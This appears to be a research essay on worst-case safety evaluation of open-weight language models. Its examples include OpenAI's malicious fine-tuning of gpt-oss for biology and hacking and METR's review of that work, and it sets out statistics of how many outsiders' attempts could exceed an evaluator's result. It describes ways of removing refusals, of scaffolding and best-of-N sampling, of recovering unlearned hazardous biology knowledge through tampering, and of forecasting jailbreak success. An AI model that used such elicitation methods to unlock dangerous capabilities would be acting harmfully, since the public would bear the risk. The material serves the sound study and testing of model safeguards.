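For the biology version, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while it reasoned, because OpenAI had previously found that browsing raises scores on biology evaluations. The training data combined published question sets, OpenAI's own datasets, and laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model, o3, had planted errors for gpt-oss to find. The researchers added the protocols because, in early experiments, the model trailed human experts most at finding such errors.

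OpenAI then tested the fine-tuned model on four proxy tasks. On long written questions about creating biological threats, it passed the approximate expert baseline of 20%, whereas the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. On ProtocolQA, which asks for the mistake in a published laboratory protocol, the fine-tuned model stayed below the expert baseline of 54%. TroubleshootingBench is a similar test built from 52 protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online. On this test, the fine-tuned model also scored below the 36.4% that OpenAI gave for a strong human expert.

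The fourth task tested tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up in a laboratory. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on this task and did worse on the other three. The comparison mattered to the researchers because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests with OpenAI, and the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 on them.

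The researchers also looked for easy gains that an attacker might find. They had the model answer each question many times independently and took the most common answer, but this didn't raise the scores. They also considered whether an attacker could benefit from teaching the model more biology. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology-related text in some of gpt-oss's training data, but not in that of o4-mini, a model with similar general ability. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they did about equally well in biology. The researchers took this as a sign that restoring the biology text might not give an attacker a quick gain. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody retrained gpt-oss with the missing text.

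### Training for hacking

For the hacking version, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text. They trained the model on 264 of these and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They also tested it on five simulated computer networks, where an attack requires several steps in a row.

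After the training, the score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and OpenAI puts the fine-tuned model three percentage points below o3. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

The researchers offer several explanations. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser was little use, since the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for agentic work before release, which left less room for improvement.

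They then tried other methods:

- supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from an internal forerunner of o3
- the same fine-tuning after gpt-oss had reworded the solutions, so that they looked more like its own writing
- a scaffold that had the model propose several next steps and choose the best

None of these improved the score by more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level. But that limit applies to each method used alone, and an attacker could combine several.

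Simply trying again turned out to matter more. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted this curve to the model's pass@k on the professional challenges:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in a single attempt, and α accounts for similarity between attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are fully independent. If it is 0.5, a hundred attempts give the same chance of success as ten independent ones. The researchers estimated from the fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. The estimate is rough, partly because the formula always approaches 100%, which assumes that enough attempts would solve every challenge.

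*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* discusses who could make that many attempts. A well-funded attacker could do so in private, for example while searching open-source code for flaws, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't. So the same weights could be much more dangerous in one attacker's hands than in another's, even if both used the same fine-tuning recipe.

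### Why the study may have fallen short of its own attacker

The researchers acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's full capability. Their datasets were fairly small and had gaps. They included many cryptography challenges, for instance, but no real zero-days, which are flaws that a software's makers don't yet know about. Their scaffolds were simple, and other researchers had got better results from scaffolds that divide a task among several agents. Specialised hacking software, combinations with other models, and a separate model to pick the best answer might also have helped. Many dangerous abilities also depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and an attacker might be able to restore the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data.

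The described attacker could fill most of these gaps. Someone with a million dollars could spend part of it on programmers to build a better scaffold or on specialists to write more training examples. OpenAI was surely ahead of that attacker in reinforcement learning, but it may not have been ahead in everything else the attacker might try. A comparison of labour and skill has to cover the scaffolds and the data as well.

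OpenAI says its results on the hacking challenges "likely represent lower bounds" because more scaffolding or better elicitation could raise them substantially. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, nevertheless concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability even with robust fine-tuning. Both statements can be true if the model was far enough below the High threshold, but outsiders would need to know where that threshold was to judge whether it was.

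### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) published an account of its part in October. It saw an early draft, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published account. It removed one reference to the early draft at OpenAI's request and reports that its conclusions stayed the same.

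METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. One of the six was to fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI responded by adding the protocols with planted errors. The attack OpenAI eventually tested was therefore better than the one in its draft, partly because of outsiders with limited time. This is a good reason to commission reviews, but it also suggests that other outsiders could have found further improvements.

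The two organisations count the results slightly differently. According to METR, OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR's own table adds up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

The difference may come from a recommendation that METR classed as only partly addressed. Across all reviewers, OpenAI reports acting on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had called highly urgent. One of the urgent recommendations it declined was to use best-of-N scaffolding, which picks the best of several candidates, in all of the evaluations. OpenAI had tried such scaffolds in part of the study and expected that rerunning everything would add little. That judgement may be right,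 but the researchers also thought scaffolding was one area where they might have fallen short.

METR considered one of its recommendations only partly addressed. It wanted clear criteria for when a model reaches the High threshold, including which expert baselines the model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process, and later said that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

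Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether the fine-tuned model missed High by one point or by thirty. The comparison with o3 offers only limited reassurance. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, since it had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology evaluations METR considered (all but ProtocolQA). A model slightly weaker than o3 could also be close to the threshold, and a modest improvement in elicitation might be enough to cross it.

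### The start-up outside the threat model

In a footnote, METR describes a case that OpenAI's assumptions leave out, in which a biology start-up with more resources than the described attacker heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own research and publishes the new weights. OpenAI had not asked METR to consider whether the model would be dangerous if a better-resourced organisation made it more capable in this way, deliberately or by accident.

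The start-up has no bad intentions, so it would not appear on any list of attackers, but an attacker could download its weights and build on them. This is a serious problem for Clymer's comparison. His contractors can elicit more capability than the terrorists if both begin with the developer's model and work on it themselves. If the terrorists begin with the start-up's model, they also benefit from its specialists, data and computing budget, and the contractors' original result no longer bounds what the terrorists could elicit. Even a novice, the person OpenAI's biology threshold is about, could obtain a model that only a skilled team could have made.

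OpenAI's own *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* also allows for this route, noting that dangerous skills could be a by-product of fine-tuning for benign purposes such as general science or computer security. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly advises developers to consider a distribution of possible later versions of their model. An evaluator could try to include the start-up by broadening the description of the attacker, but the description would then have to cover anyone who might improve the model and share the result. That comes close to the whole research community, which Clymer thought no red team could stand in for.

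### Absolute and marginal risk

OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what attackers already had. A model's absolute risk is the danger of what people could do with it, which a developer can judge against a fixed threshold. Its marginal risk is the danger it adds beyond what attackers could do with existing models and tools. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, the marginal risk of releasing another may be close to zero even when the absolute risk is high.

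The marginal question is easier to answer with imperfect methods, because if elicitation falls short by a similar amount for every model, the comparison between them may still be about right. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It didn't fine-tune these or give them the same tools, so most differences in the set-up favoured gpt-oss. When another open model matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss, it was probably at least as capable.

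The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the group in biology. It was clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench, slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA, level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, and within the margin of error of all three on the long written questions. On most of the evaluations, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as released. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available but would not significantly advance the frontier.

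This conclusion depended partly on timing. When SecureBio made its assessment, the strongest open model available for comparison was DeepSeek's, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while the work was under way, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The estimated marginal risk fell within weeks, although gpt-oss was no less capable.

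A developer who considers only marginal risk can also add to a gradual rise in absolute risk. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a proxy task with a danger threshold of 70, and each new release improves on the last by three points. Every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, yet the fourth release scores 72. OpenAI's researchers warn about this pattern and recommend that developers consider both kinds of risk.

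The stated conclusion of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* also changed between versions. The August 2025 abstract ends by saying that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, instead concludes that the net new harm from releasing the model "is limited". If testing failed to elicit some of the model's capabilities, this claim about marginal risk would be more likely to hold than the claim that no attacker could reach High.

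Meta relied more heavily on marginal risk when it released the weights of its Code World Model. It found the model less capable than other open-weight models in the areas it tested and inferred that the release was safe. It didn't test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Both companies tested against a described attacker, but Meta's attacker couldn't fine-tune, so its result doesn't bound what OpenAI's attacker could elicit with a seven-figure computing budget.

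### Open-weight releases since 2025

By 2026, writers on open-weight safety were saying that other developers should do what OpenAI had done. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. It is unclear whether any developer has done the full exercise for a model released in 2026. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 10 August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists chemical and biological, cyber, and loss-of-control risks under preparedness. But a developer can assess all of these on the model as released, so the list doesn't show that Meta fine-tuned the model as an attacker would.

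The models that OpenAI used for comparison are now well behind its newer ones. Even in August 2025, o3 was no longer the company's most capable model in biology, since OpenAI was already treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High in that category. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models, including the fastest and cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

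Open-weight models have improved as well. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known tests of reasoning. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, set the state of the art in searching and browsing the web, the skill that OpenAI had trained into gpt-oss to raise its biology scores. A developer who argued in late 2026 that a new model adds little to the existing open ones would be comparing it with much stronger models than OpenAI had for gpt-oss. The developer would also be assuming that those models were safe to release, whether or not anyone had tried to fine-tune them for harm.

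## The view that many independent attempts will beat one evaluator

Zhang proposes six attributes for describing an attacker, but the number of attackers is not one of them. A popular open-weight model may attract thousands of people. Even if none of them is better than the evaluator, one may get a higher score by luck or by trying something the evaluator didn't.

Later teams have sometimes improved on an evaluator's first result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that third parties reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, cite InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking challenges. The first report on it gave success rates of up to 40%, and a later team reached 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks. They attribute such gains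 to accumulated knowledge, added effort or luck, and argue that relying on a single team may not be enough.

It is hard to predict how much knowledge and effort will add, but the gain from luck across many attempts is easier to calculate because it follows from a few assumptions about how scores vary.

### How far the best attempt lies above the average

Count as one attempt any pairing of a fine-tuning recipe with a prompting scheme. The evaluator makes m attempts, and the outsiders make N between them. Suppose the attempts are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change the probability of any set of scores. Less formally, knowing who made an attempt tells you nothing about how well it will do. Then every attempt is equally likely to come out on top (ignoring ties), and

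P(outsiders' best > evaluator's result) = N / (N + m).

If an evaluator makes 40 attempts and other actors make 1,000, the probability that the other actors get the best score is 1,000/1,040, or 96%. The evaluator would need 19,000 attempts to cut that to 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores, and the attempts don't have to be independent. But a gap of half a point may not matter, and the size of the gap depends on how widely the scores vary.

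If the attempts are independent and each score is below v with probability F(v), the highest of n scores is below v with probability F(v)ⁿ, because all n scores must be below v. For normally distributed scores, this gives the second column of the table. The last two columns apply it to an example in which the outsiders' scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 3, and the danger threshold is 70. The numbers in this example and the other worked examples below are invented.

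| Independent attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score | Chance that at least one passes 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 64.6 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 67.5 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 69.7 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 71.6 | 99% |

The expected best score among 1,000 outsiders is close to the threshold, although a typical attempt falls 10 points short. An evaluator who was no better than the outsiders and made 20 attempts would expect a best score of 65.6, about four points below the outsiders' expected best.

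Each additional outsider adds less to the expected best score. Going from 1,000 outsiders to 10,000 raises it by less than two points. The spread of their scores matters much more. If the standard deviation were 6 instead of 3, the best of 1,000 attempts would average 79.4. With a standard deviation of 3, reaching that average would take about ten billion attempts. Whether outsiders will beat an evaluator therefore depends less on how many there are than on how much their results differ, which can only be determined by measurement.

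### What a lead is worth

Few people would accept exchangeability for a serious evaluator. OpenAI, for instance, had a better reinforcement-learning system than almost anyone who downloaded gpt-oss.

If the evaluator's attempts average 60 and the outsiders' average 50, with the same spread as before, the best of 1,000 outsiders averages 59.7. The evaluator's 10-point lead roughly cancels the outsiders' advantage in numbers, and an evaluator who makes a single attempt will beat all 1,000 of them a little more than half the time. If the evaluator makes 20 attempts and keeps the best, its expected result rises to 65.6, about six points above the outsiders' best.

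The number of outsiders determines how large a lead the evaluator needs to break even with a single attempt, but it does not by itself show that the evaluator will lose. The required lead is about 3.2 standard deviations against 1,000 independent outsiders and 3.9 against 10,000. A developer who claims such a lead has to justify its estimates of both the difference between the averages and the spread among the outsiders.

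### Outsiders who use the same methods

The table assumes that outsiders work independently, but they usually read the same papers, use the same training software and copy one another's settings. If the method they all use is poor, a thousand attempts with it will all be poor.

One simple way to model this is to split each outsider's score into a part that all of them share and a part that is their own. The correlation ρ is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. Only the differences between outsiders help the best one pull away from the rest, so the expected best becomes

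μ + σ √(1 − ρ) eₙ,

where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and eₙ the number from the table's second column. At a correlation of 0.75, the square root is one half, and the gain from numbers halves. In the original example with a mean of 60, the best of 1,000 outsiders averages 64.9 instead of 69.7. The chance that anyone passes 70 falls from 35% to about 3%. With 10,000 outsiders it is still only 5% or 6%, compared with 99% if they were independent.

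If the evaluator uses the shared methods too, it also needs only half the lead. But a method that appears after the evaluation shifts all the outsiders' scores together, and not the evaluator's. Correlation between the outsiders' results lowers their best result on average, but most of the remaining uncertainty then comes from unexpected changes that affect all the outsiders, which the evaluator cannot reduce by averaging.

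People also share methods to improve on them, which the correlation model leaves out. Suppose 100 outsiders reach a best score of 67.5 and publish the recipe, and another 100 start from it. If the second group's scores average 67.5 with the same spread of 3, their best will average 75, well above what 10,000 independent attempts would reach. Assuming an average of 67.5 for the second group is generous, since improvements tend to get harder and part of the first group's best score was probably luck that won't carry over. Still, sharing can help outsiders when they build on a method, even though it can hold them back when they only copy it.

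### The chance of crossing a threshold

For some dangers the score matters less than whether anybody succeeds at all. If each of k independent attempts has the same chance p of success, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for a model's repeated attempts at one problem, but it applies equally well to attempts by different people. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous model, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will produce one.

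An evaluator would be unlikely to notice a chance that small, because 40 attempts would all fail 96% of the time. After 40 failures and no successes, the evaluator can still calculate an upper limit on p. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value of p at which 40 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05 gives about 7%. If the true chance were anywhere near that, at least one of 1,000 outsiders would almost certainly succeed.

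The total risk from 1,000 attempts stays within 5% only if each attempt has less than about a 0.005% chance of success. An evaluator relying on sampling alone would need about 58,000 clean runs to establish this with 95% confidence, and no one is going to fine-tune a large model that many times. A developer who wants to claim that the risk is low therefore needs evidence beyond the absence of successes, such as scores that stay far below the threshold or an argument about why the task is out of reach. The 7% limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, because 40 clean runs are also compatible with a chance of zero.

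The chance that at least one attempt succeeds also depends on whether the attempts are independent. An average chance of 0.1% per attempt could mean that each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance, in which case the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 63%. It could also mean that there is a 10% probability that this kind of fine-tuning works at all, and that each attempt has a 1% chance if it does. The probability of at least one success is then only about 10%, because there is a 90% probability that none of the attempts can work.

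*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds a related pattern in repeated attempts to solve mathematical problems and to jailbreak models. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, it falls much more slowly, following a power law, because some problems have success chances very close to zero. A forecaster who is unsure how hard a dangerous task is must average over easy and hard possibilities in a similar way. After many attempts, most of the remaining chance of failure comes from the possibility that the task is hard.

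### Ceilings and unusual tails

A test score can't exceed 100%, and the model's own ceiling may be well below that. The normal distribution has no upper limit, so it can predict impossible gains.

Lourie, He and Cho (2025) give the best evidence that there is a limit to what search can achieve, in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*. They trained 1,024 models in each of three scenarios, with random hyperparameters (settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate). One scenario was fine-tuning a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Near the best settings, results behaved as if there were a highest possible average score, with a little normally distributed noise from the random seed. This description fitted the best 57% of the fine-tuning runs and between a third and a half of the runs in the other two scenarios.

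If the score varies smoothly with the settings, it is nearly flat around its peak and falls with the square of the distance from it. When d settings matter, the fraction of random choices that land within δ of the best score is then proportional to δ^(d/2). Ignoring seed noise, a searcher with four settings that matter therefore needs about four times as many runs to halve the remaining gap. Suppose the ceiling is 66 and ten runs reach 63. Then 40 runs should reach about 64.5 and 160 about 65.3, and no number of runs would reach 70.

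A ceiling like this would be a good answer to the many-attempts view if outsiders had to search the same space as the evaluator, but they don't. In the fine-tuning experiment, Lourie and colleagues varied five settings and kept the model and data fixed. Outsiders can collect new data, use a different training method or build a new scaffold. Each of these may have a different ceiling, so an evaluator who has nearly reached one ceiling has learned little about the others.

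The tail can also be longer than a normal distribution suggests. A standard result in extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, is that the best of many independent draws can settle into only three kinds of distribution after rescaling. One has a fixed upper limit. Another arises from distributions such as the normal, where the maximum grows slowly as draws are added. The third arises when extreme values are common enough that the maximum keeps making large jumps. Test scores are capped, so they can't follow the third pattern indefinitely, but they might resemble it over the range that matters.

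For example, suppose that 1% of recipes contain an idea that adds 10 points. An evaluator with 40 attempts has a 67% chance of missing the idea, and its scores would then look normally distributed with a mean of 60. Among 1,000 outsiders, about ten would find the idea, and the best of them would score between 74 and 75. A normal distribution fitted to the evaluator's scores would have predicted a best score of 69.7.

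### Outsiders who are weaker than the evaluator

The calculation should count only serious attempts, which may be far fewer than downloads. Most people who download a model will never fine-tune it, and most who do will be less skilled than a developer's own staff. In the running example, if only ten of the 1,000 outsiders can match the evaluator and the rest can't come close, the expected best falls to 64.6.

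But a low average is reassuring only if the spread is also small. If outsiders average 50 with a standard deviation of 6, the expected best score in 1,000 attempts is 69.4, almost the same as if they averaged 60 with a standard deviation of 3. A mixed crowd of amateurs and specialists is likely to have both a low average and a wide spread. The red team in Clymer's essay for Redwood Research only had to stay ahead of a fairly narrow group, lone-wolf terrorists. Staying ahead of a more varied group is harder because the evaluator has to beat its few best members.

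The same is true of a threshold. When outsiders have different chances of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is one minus the product of their individual chances of failure. If 990 outsiders have no chance and ten have a 10% chance each, the average is still 0.1%, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 65%, slightly higher than if all 1,000 had a 0.1% chance.

### Luck in the test

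A model's test score depends partly on ability and partly on luck, and the highest of many scores usually reflects some good luck. The best of 1,000 scores therefore overstates the ability of the model that earned it.

Suppose half of the variance in the running example's scores is test noise, which would change if the models took a fresh version of the test. The top score would still average 69.7, but the model that earned it would average only 64.9 on a retest. The most capable of the 1,000 models would average 66.9, though nobody could tell from one round of testing which model that was. Noise would then account for nearly three of the ten points that the outsiders seemed to gain by making many attempts, and an outsider who picked the top scorer would lose two more.

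Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, give an example of how much picking the best of many runs can raise a score. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, 2,100 times across four language tasks. Within each task they changed only the random seeds, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. On one task, deciding whether one sentence implies another, the best of 625 runs scored 77.3%, while earlier papers with the same model and set-up had reported about 70%. The expected best score was still rising at the largest number of runs.

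However, they chose the best run with the same 277 examples that they used to score it. At that accuracy, a test of 277 examples has a sampling error of about 2.5 points, so luck probably explains part of the seven-point gain. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because some starting weights did well repeatedly. One of the 25 sets ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. The runs' scores were also far from normally distributed. Some runs failed completely and scored about the same as always guessing the most common answer. These failures inflate the standard deviation, so using it in the formula for the best of many runs would exaggerate how far the successful runs rise above the average.

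The evaluator's reported result is also the best of several attempts, so it tends to be too high. If half the variance in scores is due to noise, an evaluator whose best of 20 attempts scored 65.6 would expect about 62.8 on a retest. Evaluators can remove this bias by choosing the best recipe on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

An attacker may benefit from a lucky success that a retest would not reproduce. Someone breaking into computers needs to succeed only once, so the successful attempt doesn't have to be repeatable. But luck that comes from the test itself, such as a correct guess on a multiple-choice question, doesn't help an attacker.

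### Expected-best curves

An evaluator who has trained several versions of a model can use their scores to estimate how much additional attempts would raise the best score. Most reports give only the highest score. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card and colleagues, 2019) instead proposes reporting a curve of the expected best score for each number of attempts, up to the number made.

The method sorts the B observed scores from lowest to highest and treats them as the whole distribution. The chance that the best of n draws is the i-th score is then (i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ, and the expected best is the average of the scores weighted by these chances. If five runs score 56, 58, 60, 62 and 64, the curve is at 60 for one attempt, 61.6 for two and 63.2 for five. A curve still climbing steeply at the end is a sign that the evaluator stopped too early.

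Such curves can also show that the best recipe depends on how many settings are tried. In one experiment in *Show Your Work*, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, classified film reviews better than a neural network when the researchers allowed fewer than ten random choices of settings, but the neural network did better with more. An evaluator with a small budget could likewise settle on a recipe that works quickly and miss a better one that outsiders would tune for longer.

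The curve can't show what would happen with more attempts than the evaluator ran. It never rises above the highest observed score, so it levels off near the end even if further attempts would do better. *Show Your Work* warns that this flattening is not evidence of a ceiling, and the paper makes no claim about larger numbers of attempts.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that, within that range, the estimate is also too low on average, because the formula can count the same run twice. For the best of two runs from the five above, the formula gives 61.6. Averaging over pairs of different runs removes the bias and gives 62.0. The difference is small here, but underestimating a capability is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test. The error bars are a more serious problem. Tang and colleagues simulated 50 runs at a time and computed 95% confidence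 intervals by resampling the observed scores, a common method. For the best of 20 attempts, the intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

*Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023), an earlier paper by Lourie, He and Cho, solves this problem with confidence bands that hold for any distribution of scores. But the bands become very wide for more than a few attempts. In a later test by Lourie and colleagues, bands of this kind built from 48 runs gave no useful information about the best of more than eight attempts. The 40 clean runs have the same limitation, because a few dozen observations contain almost no direct information about what happens once in a thousand tries.

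### Extrapolating to many more attempts

To go further, the evaluator has to assume something about the shape of the tail. In the example with 40 runs, a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 3, the expected best of 1,000 attempts is 69.7 if the distribution is normal. But 40 runs leave the standard deviation uncertain, between about 2.5 and 3.9 at 95% confidence. Even if the mean is exactly right, the expected best could be anywhere from 68 to 72.5, a range that includes the threshold. With only ten runs, the range would be about 67 to 78.

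Lourie and colleagues assumed their own shape, a ceiling with normal noise, and fitted it to the best of the 48 runs. The resulting confidence bands extended past the 48 runs and contained the true curve whenever the wider, assumption-free bands did. This gives an evaluator choosing settings within a fixed recipe a practical way to estimate how much additional tuning would help. However, the method requires choosing settings at random, and evaluators normally choose them by judgement.

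The most ambitious extrapolation is in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, where Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a few hundred prompts to predict whether any of many thousands would get a harmful answer from a model. A prompt that fails once may still have a small chance of working, so they measured that chance for each prompt and called it the elicitation probability. They then extrapolated from the ten prompts with the highest probabilities to rarer and more effective ones.

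In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln p by a constant, where p is the probability that the best prompt one would expect to find elicits the behavior. Suppose −ln p is 8 for the best of 100 prompts and 4 for the best of 1,000, which means those prompts work 0.03% and about 2% of the time. If the trend continues, −ln p is 2 for the best of 10,000 and 1 for the best of 100,000, and those prompts work 14% and 37% of the time. An evaluator who tried only a few hundred prompts would have concluded that the language model was almost perfectly safe.

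The researchers checked their forecasts on requests for harmful information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict how well the best of 10,000 to 90,000 would work. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a distribution to all the prompts. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

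An evaluator could try the same with fine-tuning recipes in place of prompts, but the study doesn't show that recipes follow the same trend. Each new recipe also requires a training run, while trying another prompt takes little effort. With only 40 recipes, the top ten would be a quarter of the sample, too large a share to count as a tail, compared with 1% for the top ten of 1,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues also warn that the forecast depends heavily on which ten prompts score highest, and that the sample may be too small to contain the extreme cases.

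Kazdan and colleagues show why a trend that looks straight over a few attempts can bend later. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. The first term dominates at the start, so extending the trend from the first ten attempts would predict that 0.5% of problems remain unsolved after 1,000. The true figure is 5%, because the second term shrinks so slowly. This forecast overestimates how much repeated attempts achieve, and other curves would lead to the opposite error. The researchers forecast better by estimating how difficulty varies across problems and spending most of their attempts on the hardest ones, which determine success over many attempts but produce only failures in a short test.

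All of these forecasts assume that later attempts resemble the ones in the sample. Jones and colleagues assume that users draw their prompts from the same distribution as the evaluator and don't adapt to the model's answers, and Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which an attempt learns from previous ones. But outsiders can adapt to the model's answers and learn from earlier attempts. An evaluator's own recipes also aren't a random sample of what outsiders would try. One team with one set of habits chose them all, so they probably vary too little.

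Evaluators could pay outsiders to compete before a release and so sample their attempts. Petrov and Volkov propose bounties for this and tested the idea with two hacking competitions, which offered $7,500 in prizes. The teams built agents rather than fine-tuning models, but a developer could run a similar contest for fine-tuning recipes, using a harmless proxy task. Entry would still be voluntary. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that specialise in AI for hacking, and none took part.

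## Whether prompting still adds to what fine-tuning reaches

How far outsiders can get ahead of an evaluator depends mostly on how much their results vary, and some of that variation comes from how they prompt a model after training it. In the earlier example, the outsiders' scores averaged 60 with a standard deviation of 3, and the best of 1,000 attempts averaged 69.7. Suppose half of that variance came from their choice of prompts, tools and scaffolds. If fine-tuning made those choices irrelevant, the standard deviation would fall to about 2.1 and the expected best score to 66.9, which is 3.1 points below the threshold of 70 instead of 0.3.

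Researchers who think fine-tuning reveals everything a prompt can reveal would expect something like this, because training would already provide the benefit of a better prompt. But their inequality only compares a fine-tuned model given a plain prompt with an untuned model given a clever one, so it doesn't cover an outsider who fine-tunes the model and also gives it a clever prompt.

### How an evaluator can miss the best pair

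Suppose an evaluator has two recipes and two prompting schemes, with these (invented) scores:

| Recipe | Plain prompt | Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| A: trains on short worked answers | 60 | 63 |
| B: trains on long records of tool use | 56 | 71 |

The evaluator compares the fine-tuning recipes using the plain prompt, picks A, then adds the scaffold to A and reports 63. B with the scaffold is the best pair and scores 71, which crosses the threshold, but the evaluator trained B without ever testing it with the scaffold.

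Suppose also that the untuned model scores 40 with the plain prompt and 55 with the scaffold. Recipe A with a plain prompt then beats any score that prompting alone can get from the untuned model, as the inequality requires, but 63 is still not an upper bound.

The evaluator misses the best pair because the scaffold adds 15 points to B and only 3 to A. If it added the same amount to both, A would stay ahead and choosing the recipe first would be safe. A small difference would also be harmless. For example, if the scaffold added 6 points to B, A would still score higher, 63 to 62. Tuning one thing at a time can miss the best pair only when the better recipe under one prompting scheme is the worse one under another.

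Testing the missing pair would have taken little extra compute, since the evaluator had already done B's training run. With four recipes and five prompting schemes, testing all twenty pairs takes only four training runs. Testing B with a scaffold that suits it is harder, because that scaffold may not exist yet, and an evaluator has little reason to spend weeks building one for a recipe that seems to perform worse.

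### Fine-tuning compared with unseen prompts

The best evidence for absorption comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove a chosen kind of knowledge, to try to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured that knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. They kept eight versions from each method and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models.

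They then tried to recover the knowledge in eleven ways. Five changed the prompt, including a human-written prompt and automated searches for text to add. The other six tampered with the model itself. Two disturbed its internal activity, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, in one case on harmless text. The fine-tuning runs were tiny, with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

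On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two fine-tuning runs on biology papers did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks, and often much better. The original model scored 70% on the biology questions, and the most successful version from each of the eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32%. Prompt attacks raised none of these eight versions above 39%, while tampering brought seven of them to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but its unlearning method had damaged the model so much that its writing was often not fluent.

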